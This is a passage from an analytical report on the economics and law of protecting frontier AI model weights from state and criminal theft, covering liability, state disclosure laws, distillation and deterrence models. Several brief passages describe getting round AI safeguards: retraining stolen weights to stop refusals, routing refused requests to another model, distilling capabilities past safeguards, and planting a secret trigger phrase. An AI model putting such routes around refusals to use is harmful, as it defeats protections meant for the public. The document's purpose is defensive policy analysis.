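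Kunreuther and Heal's point about planes also applies, though less exactly. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended their analysis to other events that can happen only once. The theft of similar models is close to such an event, because a thief who has copied one gains less from copying another. If a developer expects a rival's weights to leak anyway, protecting its own does less to keep the technology from the thief. Protection also does less for the developer's sales, because the thief can compete by running the rival's model.

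The weakest link may also be a supplier. Attackers got into Home Depot through one of its suppliers, and the Council of Economic Advisers warns that a flaw in the software running a cloud provider's machines can expose all of its customers. AI developers that rent computers from the same provider share that risk, however much they spend on security for their own staff and offices.

### Are stolen weights an externality?

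The argument that developers spend too little on protecting weights has five premises:

1. A thief could use the weights to harm people other than the developer.
2. Those outside losses would be large compared with the developer's own.
3. The developer sets its security budget by its own losses.
4. Nobody makes the developer pay for the losses of others.
5. More spending would lower the chance that a thief gets a model this capable.

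The first premise is the easiest to accept, because a thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Most of the disagreement is about the second. A developer also has a lot to lose, including its lead, revenue and reputation. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, when hackers steal a company's intellectual property, the company loses exclusive use of its discoveries, its expected revenue falls, and investors charge it more for capital because they doubt that it can protect what it owns.

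This reply matters because γ is the ratio of outsiders' losses to the developer's own. Suppose the theft of a model would cost outsiders $10 billion. If it would cost the developer $100 million, γ is 100, and under the first breach function the budget that is best for everyone is about ten times what the developer would choose. If the developer would also lose $10 billion, γ is 1 and the best budget is only about 1.4 times the developer's choice, because a company with its whole business at stake already has a strong reason to protect its weights.

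But the developer's losses depend on what the thief does. Revenue falls if the thief sells a competing service or helps others to build one. The theft must become public to damage the developer's reputation or raise its cost of capital, and the Council cites an estimate that as many as 71% of breaches go undetected. A thief who runs the model in secret and sells nothing may cost the developer very little, however much the model harms others. The reply is therefore much stronger for theft by a commercial rival than for theft by an intelligence service.

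The third premise describes a company that cares only about profit. Some managers will spend more because they care about the public or fear new laws, though competitors who spend less may pressure them to stop. The fourth premise depends on the law. The fifth premise can fail when a less protected developer holds a similar model, because extra spending by the careful developer then mostly protects its own business.

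So the argument that developers underspend on security is good when a model leads the field and the likely thief would keep quiet. It doesn't show how large the shortfall is. There are no records of past losses to estimate γ from for a frontier model, and the 2015 extension still assumes risk neutrality.

### Liability and insurance

The most direct remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm to others. Varian showed that, in the total-effort case, the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost should face a charge equal to everyone else's losses. That party then weighs the full loss against the cost of preventing it and chooses the level of effort that is best for the group as a whole.

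This strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was careless, fails in the weakest-link case. If firm A must compensate firm B for every failure, B has no reason to make an effort, and A cannot make up for B's lack of effort. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of care and only firms that fall short of it pay. In the example of the shared system, the standard would be about 1.8 units of effort for each firm. B would meet it, because falling short would make B responsible for A's $10 million as well.

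Either rule requires someone to trace the harm to its source. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months of forensic work to identify the bag that destroyed the plane over Lockerbie. Proving that a foreign government used a particular stolen model in a particular attack could be even harder. A developer cannot pay more than it owns, so the public would still bear the largest losses even after a successful lawsuit.

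Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. In the airline example, an insurer that covers only one airline would offer it a discount of at most $180 for screening if the other airline did not screen. A single insurer for both could require both to screen and offer each a discount of $200. In Shim's theoretical model, cyber-insurance makes underinvestment worse when attacks are untargeted.

### Mandates and subsidies that stall at the minimum

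A mandate can move everyone at once, which makes it a natural answer to Kunreuther and Heal's coordination problem. Money can do the same. A fine of slightly more than $5 on each airline that does not screen would make screening worthwhile even for an airline whose partner refused. Both would then screen, nobody would pay the fine, and each would save $95. A subsidy of the same size would work equally well, but the government would have to pay it. (An industry association could also do the job, if its members refused bags from airlines that did not screen.)

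For model weights, a minimum standard also strengthens the weakest link, at least among the developers the law can reach. But it has to specify something inspectors can check. RAND's experts could not agree about SL4 and SL5, so legislators would find it easiest to write rules for the lower levels, which give the least protection against a state.

Firms may also treat a minimum as a target. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) simulates a Japanese government scheme that will rate companies' security from three to five stars. Customers can look up the ratings, so a higher rating brings in more business. In the simulation, three stars cost a company 60,000 units of money and four stars 75,000. Companies aim for three stars once about 11% of the market has adopted the scheme, and for four stars once about 66% has.

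Kanai and Matsuura then cut the cost of three stars to 50,000, as a subsidy might, and changed nothing else. Companies joined sooner but never moved up to four stars, because the step up now cost 25,000 and was worth at most 20,000 in extra business and about 4,400 in avoided losses. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap".

The simulation is only a warning, because Kanai and Matsuura chose the figures and the scheme has no results yet. In their model, a cheaper rating also means weaker protection. They expect real subsidies to work better, because those would lower the price without weakening protection. The trap also depends on how the subsidy works. If companies kept the same 10,000 when they sought four stars, the step up would again cost 15,000 and would be profitable once enough of the market had joined.

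Mandates carry a similar risk, because a large penalty pushes companies up to the legal minimum but gives them no reason to go further. Kanai and Matsuura suggest that customers could give them a reason by insisting on a higher rating. They also say that a top rating might attract state attackers by showing that a company has something valuable, though attackers can easily identify frontier AI developers without a rating.

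### What California and New York require

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or failures of a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage, so the total excludes a large part of the developer's private loss.

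The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers, whether by insiders or outsiders. The law does not define "unreleased", so it is somewhat unclear whether the term covers a model that customers can use over the internet but whose weights the developer has never published. The law also sets no minimum level of protection. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

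Developers must follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Each penalty would be less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest developer with these duties. Because the penalty applies to broken promises, cautious developers have a reason to promise little. Publication may still help if customers, investors or insurers compare the frameworks. But developers can redact details to protect their security, and readers would need those details to judge how well the weights are protected.

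New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. In November 2025, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* praised the bill for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and called for federal agencies to have the power to set minimum standards. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

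The final version is much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists an identically worded duty to cover the security of unreleased weights. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act has lower fines than the original proposal and does not require outside audits. But the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White point out that the act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services power to make rules. New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

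The definition of an incident in California's SB 53 matters more than the reporting deadline. The theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would have no duty under the law to report the theft if nobody had yet been killed or injured as a result.

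## What stolen model weights are worth to a state

A thief who can sell a customer database for $1 million has a prize, G, of $1 million. A government that copies model weights may never sell them, so its prize is harder to work out. It wants strategic value, which is how much an asset adds to a state's power relative to its rivals. A machine that decrypts an enemy's orders has strategic value even though it brings in no revenue.

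The strategic value of stolen weights is relative, so it can fall even when the weights stay the same. If a second government steals them, the first government's copy works as well as before but gives that government less of an advantage.

### Why the obvious figures are wrong

The value of stolen weights to a state is harder to estimate than what the developer spent on training, what a buyer would pay for a stolen copy, or what the developer would lose from the theft. In an invented example, two governments consider stealing the same model. Country A has a good AI laboratory and will have an equal model in 3 months without the theft, while Country B would need 18 months. Each government values having the model at $100 million a month.

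| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training the model | $500 million | $500 million |
| Resale price of a stolen copy | $100 million | $100 million |
| Developer's own loss | $50 million | $50 million |
| Wait for an equal model without theft | 3 months | 18 months |
| **Strategic value of the theft (G)** | **$300 million** | **$1.8 billion** |

The top three rows are the same for both countries, yet G is six times as large for Country B.

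The cost of training limits G for a country that could train an equal model immediately, because it would not pay more to steal the model than to make it. This limit does not apply to a country that cannot get the chips or the engineers at any price. The resale price reflects what the weights are worth to the buyer, and the state selling them may turn down every offer because it loses part of its advantage when another government gets the same model. The developer's loss can be small if an intelligence service keeps the theft quiet, even if the model is very useful to that service.

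### Selling the model, or learning how it was made

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hasty blog post, argues that a state would struggle to profit from stolen weights. A state such as Russia has fewer AI chips than OpenAI and would have fewer customers to spread its costs over, so it could not match OpenAI's prices. It might do better with a stolen model that the developer had not yet released, but the developer could then release the model and undercut the state's price.

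Selling access to the public would also expose the theft. Banerjee points out that a developer can train a model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious competitor's service. A private sale to another government is safer. Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay more than $100 million, but doubts that the weights would be worth much to the buyer if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind.

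Banerjee also expects a thief to learn little from the weights about how to build the next model, because they reveal the model's architecture but not much else. One exception would be a model trained on the developer's internal documents, which might reveal their contents to a thief who asked the right questions. A thief skilled enough to take the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's technical secrets, which are more useful for building the next model.

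### Using the model without its safeguards

Military and intelligence agencies have a stronger reason to want the weights. A thief can use the model without the developer monitoring it, and Nevo told 80,000 Hours that further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

There is some evidence that state-linked users want a capable model that does not refuse their requests. In 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them, so these users had an alternative to theft.

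A government that runs a stolen model on its own machines also avoids the risk of its requests reaching a foreign company. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had been passing some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One customer, which Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had submitted surveillance-camera records of a single person for analysis, which meant that those records went to an American company. But a government can get the same privacy from any model it can download, so theft adds only the difference in ability between that model and the stolen one.

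### Speeding up AI research

Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal is one that speeds up AI research and that its developer uses internally but has not released. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI has a "GPT-8" that makes research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, which Banerjee thinks would make it far easier to overtake the leader.

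Theft alone would not put a state ahead, because the leader still has the model. Suppose the leader starts 12 months of ordinary work ahead. Over the next year, it uses the model to do 60 months' worth of work, while a follower without the model does 12, so the gap grows to 60 months. If the follower steals the model on the first day and gets the same benefit from it, the gap stays at 12 months. The theft keeps the follower from falling another 48 months behind, which could be worth far more than any resale price.

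In practice the follower would probably gain less, because research also needs computers for experiments, and a country with fewer chips would get less out of the same model. Companies already use released models for this kind of research. For example, Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help develop training environments and study model architectures. Anthropic did not measure how much this sped up Alibaba's work.

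Nevo's overall estimate sounds much higher than Banerjee's. He told 80,000 Hours that theft might give an attacker "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise". The two views are compatible because the advantage depends on what the attacker could have had without stealing. If a state can download a model two months behind the best, stealing the best released model gains it about two months. It would gain years only if it couldn't use such alternatives or if it stole something far ahead of them. Nevo was speaking when GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were the standard examples, so his estimate may not hold for every later model.

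### Breaking codes

A recent discovery shows that a model's abilities can matter to a state without having a market price. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, urged operators of systems that hold classified information to change their encryption immediately. NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It recommended post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

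The agency did not say which systems were affected. On the same day, it published the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The statement says that the advances do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that OpenAI and Anthropic issued a further statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* against confusing these findings with research that Anthropic published on 30 November. That research concerned two of the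 newer, post-quantum methods, which the undisclosed findings do not affect.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. A government with a large archive of intercepted messages could learn a great deal from a model that could decrypt them, even if the government never earned money from it. Neither the cost of training the model nor the developer's lost sales would show how much the model was worth to that government.

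The thief might not need the weights, though, because a mathematical method can fit in a short document, which is much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of data. The weights would be more useful for finding further weaknesses the developer had not discovered.

Defenders can reduce the value of such a theft by changing their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. That will protect future messages, but not those an adversary has already collected.

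### The next best route

A state that does not steal a model can still get a similar capability in other ways. Its next best route is the cheapest of these, and it limits what theft is worth:

G = (value of having the stolen weights) − (value of the next best route, after paying for it).

Suppose a model is worth $2 billion to a government, which could instead get a slightly weaker one worth $1.8 billion for $100 million. The weaker model would leave the government $1.7 billion better off, so stealing the better one is worth only $300 million more, before subtracting the cost of the attempt.

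The cheapest alternative to stealing a model is usually an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download for free. A government can run it privately and train it to stop refusing requests. If it can already do what the government needs, the government gains little by stealing a better one.

Another alternative is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Researchers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of large models. A company can also use it to copy the abilities of a competitor's model without entering the competitor's network, by asking that model millions of questions and training its own on the answers.

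American agencies say that distillation has become central to Chinese AI development. In a September warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies say distillation significantly shortened development times and reduced training costs. They call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained this way.

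Some details in the warning do not fit together. For example, it includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The overall picture has more support, because Anthropic separately counted large numbers of exchanges with Claude that it attributed to Chinese companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
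|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half Alibaba's rate. The companies also used some exchanges for other purposes, such as cleaning up data or answering their own customers' questions.

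Even at this scale, distillation need not cost much more than an attempt at theft. If each exchange cost 10 cents (an invented figure), Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $15 million. RAND allows up to $10 million for a state's standard hacking operation, which might yield nothing. Alibaba also met obstacles in its campaign, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of them, Alibaba switched to another group.

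### What distillation cannot supply

Distillation only works on a model that the copier can query. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the general public. Outsiders also can't query a model that its developer uses only internally. Distillation therefore reduces the value of stealing these models much less than it does for models the public can use.

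Safeguards can also stop others from copying some of a model's abilities. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's protections made the results worse and Zhipu gave up. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

In Anthropic's own experiments, distilling a frontier model's general reasoning could still help another model develop dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects. The original model's safeguards did not carry over.

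A state can also wait for its own researchers, or someone else's, to reach the same point. OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses in cryptography. They cited this in arguing against restrictions on American research on the subject, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a Chinese laboratory would have made the same discovery four months later, stealing it would save China four months.

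Because G depends on the alternatives to theft, blocking one can make theft more attractive. The American agencies advise AI companies to detect distillation and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. If that advice works and Country A's wait for an equal model rises from 3 months to 9, the strategic value of the theft triples, from $300 million to $900 million. This is no reason to allow distillation, but developers who stop it should expect more interest in their weights.

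### The computing power to use them

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them. How much this limits a state depends on what it wants to do with the model. At the 2024 cost of half a cent per thousand tokens, an intelligence analyst who used 10 million tokens on one investigation would spend $50. Ten thousand copies of the model running continuously at 50 tokens a second each would cost about $216,000 a day, or $79 million a year.

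A large state can afford to run a stolen model at small or large scale, but running it at large scale requires a great many advanced chips, which the state may be unable to buy. It would need that many to sell access to the model, monitor an entire population or automate AI research, but could use the model for a few difficult intelligence tasks with fewer.

The United States has been trying to restrict China's supply of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,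 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip exports by renting the chips in another country (BIS, 2026).

The rule could make a stolen model less useful by leaving the thief with fewer chips to run it on. But it could also slow Chinese companies' own training, which would make a stolen model more valuable. Suppose the rule raises Country A's wait for an equal model from 3 months to 5. G rises from $300 million to $500 million if Country A can still make full use of a stolen model, but falls to $250 million if it has only enough chips to get half the monthly value.

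The rule is unlikely to hinder an intelligence agency that wants to run a few copies of a stolen model, because it does not remove the chips a government already has. The agency would also have good reason to avoid a rented data centre abroad, where the owner might discover the model.

### How much a delay takes from the thief

A stolen model loses value as newer models appear. A simple formula can illustrate this, although nobody has fitted it to real thefts. Suppose a model is worth b dollars a month to the thief when it is new, and that this monthly value halves every h months. A thief who gets the weights on the first day collects a total of

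G₀ = bh / ln 2.

A thief who gets them T months later misses the most valuable period and collects

G(T) = G₀ · 2^(−T/h).

A delay of T therefore reduces the weights' value to the thief by G₀(1 − 2^(−T/h)). If b is $100 million a month and h is 6 months, the weights are worth about $866 million to the thief on the first day. Delaying the theft by three months reduces that value by about $254 million, and another three months reduces it by a further $179 million.

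| Delay (T) | Prize lost if value halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 months | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 6 months | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 12 months | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| 24 months | 99.6% | 94% | 75% |

So a developer can deprive a thief of most of a model's value without keeping it secret for ever. A month of protection matters most when the model is new.

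Some uses of stolen weights keep their value even after better models appear. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that he worried most about someone using a model "to do something terrible", which a more capable model a few months later would not prevent. For such uses, the thief's advantage lasts until the thief could get the same ability another way, however quickly the best models improve. Old diplomatic messages may also stay valuable for many years.

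When the model speeds up research, a delay can set the thief back further than the formula implies. In the GPT-8 example, each month without the model puts the follower another four months of work behind. A three-month delay therefore leaves it 12 months of work further behind, even if it then steals the model and matches the leader's pace.

The formula also covers only one theft. A state that could steal every new model six months after its completion would stay about six months behind indefinitely. Banerjee suggests that attackers might have only one chance, because developers would tighten their security after a theft. A state that expected this might wait to steal a more valuable model.

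## Do these models fail against state attackers?

Economists built most of these models with bank passwords, ransomware and customer databases in mind. Someone who doubts that they apply to a government trying to steal model weights could argue as follows:

1. The government's gain is not money, so nobody can weigh it against the cost of an attack.
2. Whatever the gain is, it exceeds any cost that a developer could impose.
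3. The government's budget is too large to limit what it tries.
4. It wants this particular model and will not settle for an easier target.
5. Nobody is likely to punish it.
6. The loss would be too large for models based on expected losses.

None of the six claims is quite true as stated, although several come close when the AI model is far ahead of its rivals. If all six were true, security spending couldn't deter the attack, and the usual formulas couldn't be used to set the budget.

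### One defence, two attackers

In an invented example, a developer's security improvements raise the cost of an attempt to steal its model weights from $2 million to $20 million and cut the chance of success from 50% to 10%. A criminal could sell the weights for $30 million, while a state values them at $5 billion.

| | Criminal, before | Criminal, after | State, before | State, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
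| Prize (G) | $30 million | $30 million | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of an attempt (C) | $2 million | $20 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| Chance of success (p) | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Expected gain (pG) | $15 million | $3 million | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| Net gain (pG − C) | $13 million | −$17 million | $2.498 billion | $480 million |

The security deters the criminal but not the state. It still reduces the state's chance of success on one attempt by 80%, and the developer's expected loss from that attempt falls by the same proportion.

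The state can try again, though. Ten independent attempts cost $200 million, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which is higher than a single attempt's chance against the old defences. With a prize this large, under Ebel and Mitra's formula, the state would make 31 attempts, at a cost of $620 million, for a 96% chance of success.

### Are ten attempts really ten chances?

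The 65% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a one in five chance that the developer's defences contain a hole the state could use, and that each attempt has a 50% chance of finding the hole if it exists. A single attempt still succeeds 10% of the time, but ten attempts succeed only about 20% of the time, because in four cases out of five there is no hole to find.

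A failed attempt may also alert the developer, a possibility that Ebel and Mitra's model leaves out. If each failure has a 50% chance of leading the developer to shut the state out for good, the state's chance of ever succeeding is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%,

however many attempts it planned. Good monitoring can therefore be worth as much as a large improvement in the defences themselves.

A state can partly get round this by using different kinds of attack. Ten phishing emails will probably fail for the same reason, but an agent on the staff may succeed where an attack through a supplier's software fails. States can also choose from more methods. Of the 38 that RAND listed, eight are likely infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates but feasible for at least one of the two state-level classes. So the true figure for ten attempts probably lies between 20% and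 65%, and nobody has the data to narrow that range.

### A state that attacks for profit

Some states do want money. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. American agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of funding for the country's weapons programmes (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

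The operation took almost five months. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) sets out Binance's own account of it:

- In June an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store the currency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.
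- In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after interviews with a fictitious company. The engineer even met its "CEO" by video.
- On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- Nine days later they began moving the money. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and were still taking others nearly four hours later.

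Binance also said that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each of those was a separate attempt, and the theft was the 58th, Binance stopped more than 98% of the attempts and still lost $6.3 billion. An attacker with a one in 58 chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 58 independent attempts. (This is a loose calculation, because Binance did not say what it counted as a threat, and some of the 57 may have been trivial.)

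The companies that issue some of the stolen currencies froze about $2.85 billion, which left the hackers with $3.45 billion. Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hacking at the security company DTEX, told Greig that this group quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If the launderers paid half of the remaining amount (an invented figure), North Korea would have received about $1.7 billion. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so this one theft would have paid for at least two years of them.

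This is the same calculation a criminal makes, with larger numbers. Binance was unable to deter North Korea because the prize was enormous compared with the cost of the attempts, not because North Korea had a strategic motive. The doubter therefore relies too heavily on the claim that a state's gain is not money. A state that wanted weights for strategic reasons and valued them at $6 billion would behave in much the same way.

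Binance says it is repaying its customers, so it had a strong reason to protect the money, and the theft can't be explained by a company neglecting other people's losses either. But Binance could recover part of the loss by having the currency frozen, and a developer has no similar way to freeze a stolen copy of its weights.

### What it would take to deter a state

A developer that could make success unlikely enough could deter a state without making attempts especially expensive. The claim that a state's gain exceeds any cost a developer could impose leaves out the chance of success. In the example, the state attacks as long as pG is greater than C. At a 10% chance of success, the developer would have to make each attempt cost $500 million to deter it. At 1%, $50 million would be enough, and at 0.1%, $5 million.

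There is little reason to think anyone can get the chance that low against a top-priority operation. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that most American national security agencies had failed to prevent breaches, and he described the software and hardware behind machine learning as "shockingly insecure" even by the industry's standards. The cost of an attempt is also hard to raise, because C is the cost of the cheapest route that works. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. A developer that spends millions on blocking unknown browser flaws has not raised C if a cable like that would still work.

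The value of the prize, G, can also fall. If a free model almost as good appears and G falls from $5 billion to $100 million, the expected gain from an attempt with a 10% chance of success falls to $10 million. That is less than the $20 million cost of the attempt, so the same defence now deters the state.

This also weakens the claim that a state will settle for only one particular model. A state wants a capability, and it will take the cheaper way to get it if the result is good enough. One such way is distillation, which American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of using. The claim is much more convincing for an unreleased model with no close rival.

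### Money, people and rival targets

Even states have limited budgets, and the limits constrain some states far more than others. In 2020 the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and another $2.6 billion for training, according to RAND. Ten attempts at $20 million each would cost about 5% of the $3.7 billion, but between a quarter and a half of North Korea's yearly spending, on the estimate above.

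States may find skilled people harder to get than money. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. RAND also reports that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, but that figure is little help in estimating how many of them could run an operation against a well-defended company.

In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, the attackers gained access to more organisations than they could handle. As Nevo described it to 80,000 Hours, a group believed to work for Russian foreign intelligence hid a backdoor in a SolarWinds software update, which 18,000 organisations installed. The group went on to attack just over 200 of them, or about 1%, with a person directing each intrusion by hand.

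That is reassuring for an ordinary company but much less so for a frontier AI developer. The 200 included Microsoft, the security company FireEye and the Pentagon, and a developer with a leading model would belong on any such list.

Even so, better defences can move a developer down the state's list of targets. In the example, the improved defences cut the state's net gain from $2.498 billion to $480 million. Suppose the same team of hackers could instead break into a foreign ministry, and the agency values that at $1 billion after costs. The agency would have sent the team to the developer first before the improvement, but now it sends the team to the ministry, although attacking the developer would still be worthwhile if the team had no better target.

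This protection lasts only while skilled people are scarce. If AI can do most of the work, as it did in the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, an agency can attack the ministry and the developer at the same time.

### The price of using a secret method

A state that uses a secret method of breaking into computer systems risks exposing it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when the risk is worth taking. They describe each method by its persistence, which is the chance that it will still work next year if the state doesn't use it now, and its stealth, which is the chance that it will still work next year if the state does use it now.

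The state knows what is at stake today but not what will be at stake in future years. Let s be today's stakes, V the value of owning the method, and w the value today of a dollar next year, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9. Using the method now is worth s + w × stealth × V. Waiting is worth w × persistence × V. So the state should act only if

s ≥ w × (persistence − stealth) × V.

The right-hand side is a hidden cost of the attack, which comes on top of C. V depends in turn on how the state plans to use the method:

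V = uA / [1 − w × persistence + uw × (persistence − stealth)],

where u is the chance in any year that the stakes are high enough to act, and A is the average stakes when they are.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll that sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. If persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4, the best plan is to use the method only when the stakes are at least 3. The method is then worth 5.77, and using it gives up 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, in expected future value, so stakes of 2 are too low to justify using it.

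A criminal who steals card numbers faces roughly the same stakes every year, so the best plan is to use an attack method immediately and for as long as it works. In international affairs, a few events matter far more than the rest. A state therefore has reason to save a good method for one of them, especially if the method would remain usable and using it would probably reveal it.

This could deter a state even when the cost of the attempt alone would not. Suppose the state in the example needs a method that is worth $1 billion to it across all targets, with a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.5. The hidden cost of using it is $360 million. Adding the $20 million for the attempt brings the total to $380 million, which is less than the expected gain of $500 million, so the state attacks. If the developer improves its monitoring and cuts stealth to 0.2, the hidden cost rises to $630 million,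 which is more than the expected gain, so the state saves the method for another target.

The weak point is the $1 billion. A method can't be worth more to a state than it would cost to replace, and many methods are easy to replace. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public fix when their finders began working on them. Half of the exploits took 22 days or less to build once someone had found the flaw. They also lasted well:

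- Their average life was 6.9 years.
- About a quarter did not survive 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.
- In a given stockpile, others found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year.

That is a persistence, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, of roughly 0.87 to 0.94, depending on the figure used. A state can therefore stockpile flaws and expect most of them to stay usable. States also have sources that criminals lack. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that China requires researchers and organisations with any presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers.

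Exposure therefore seriously harms an attacker only when the method takes years to rebuild, such as working an agent into a trusted job or gaining a hidden position inside an important supplier. A state may use even these methods if the stakes are high enough. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, used four previously unknown software flaws against a single target. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the attack delayed the programme by about six months.

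Ablon and Bogart's data run from 2002 to 2016, and AI may since have shortened the life of a typical flaw by helping defenders find it. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the owners of flaws have less reason to wait when those flaws become easier to rediscover. In the version of the die game where stealth is always half of persistence, the best plan is to act on a 3 or more when persistence is 0.8, but on any roll when it is 0.4. A state that expects AI-assisted repairs to eliminate its stock of flaws may decide to use them while they still work.

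The model is more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting what states will do. Axelrod and Iliev tested it on four cases whose outcomes they already knew, and they had to guess the probabilities. One case that did not fit was China's decision in 2010 to halt exports of rare-earth minerals, which are needed for electronics, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but other countries then invested in their own supplies, so China could not use the threat in the same way again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for something more important. A developer can't count on a state to be patient or to use its best methods wisely.

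### Who can be punished

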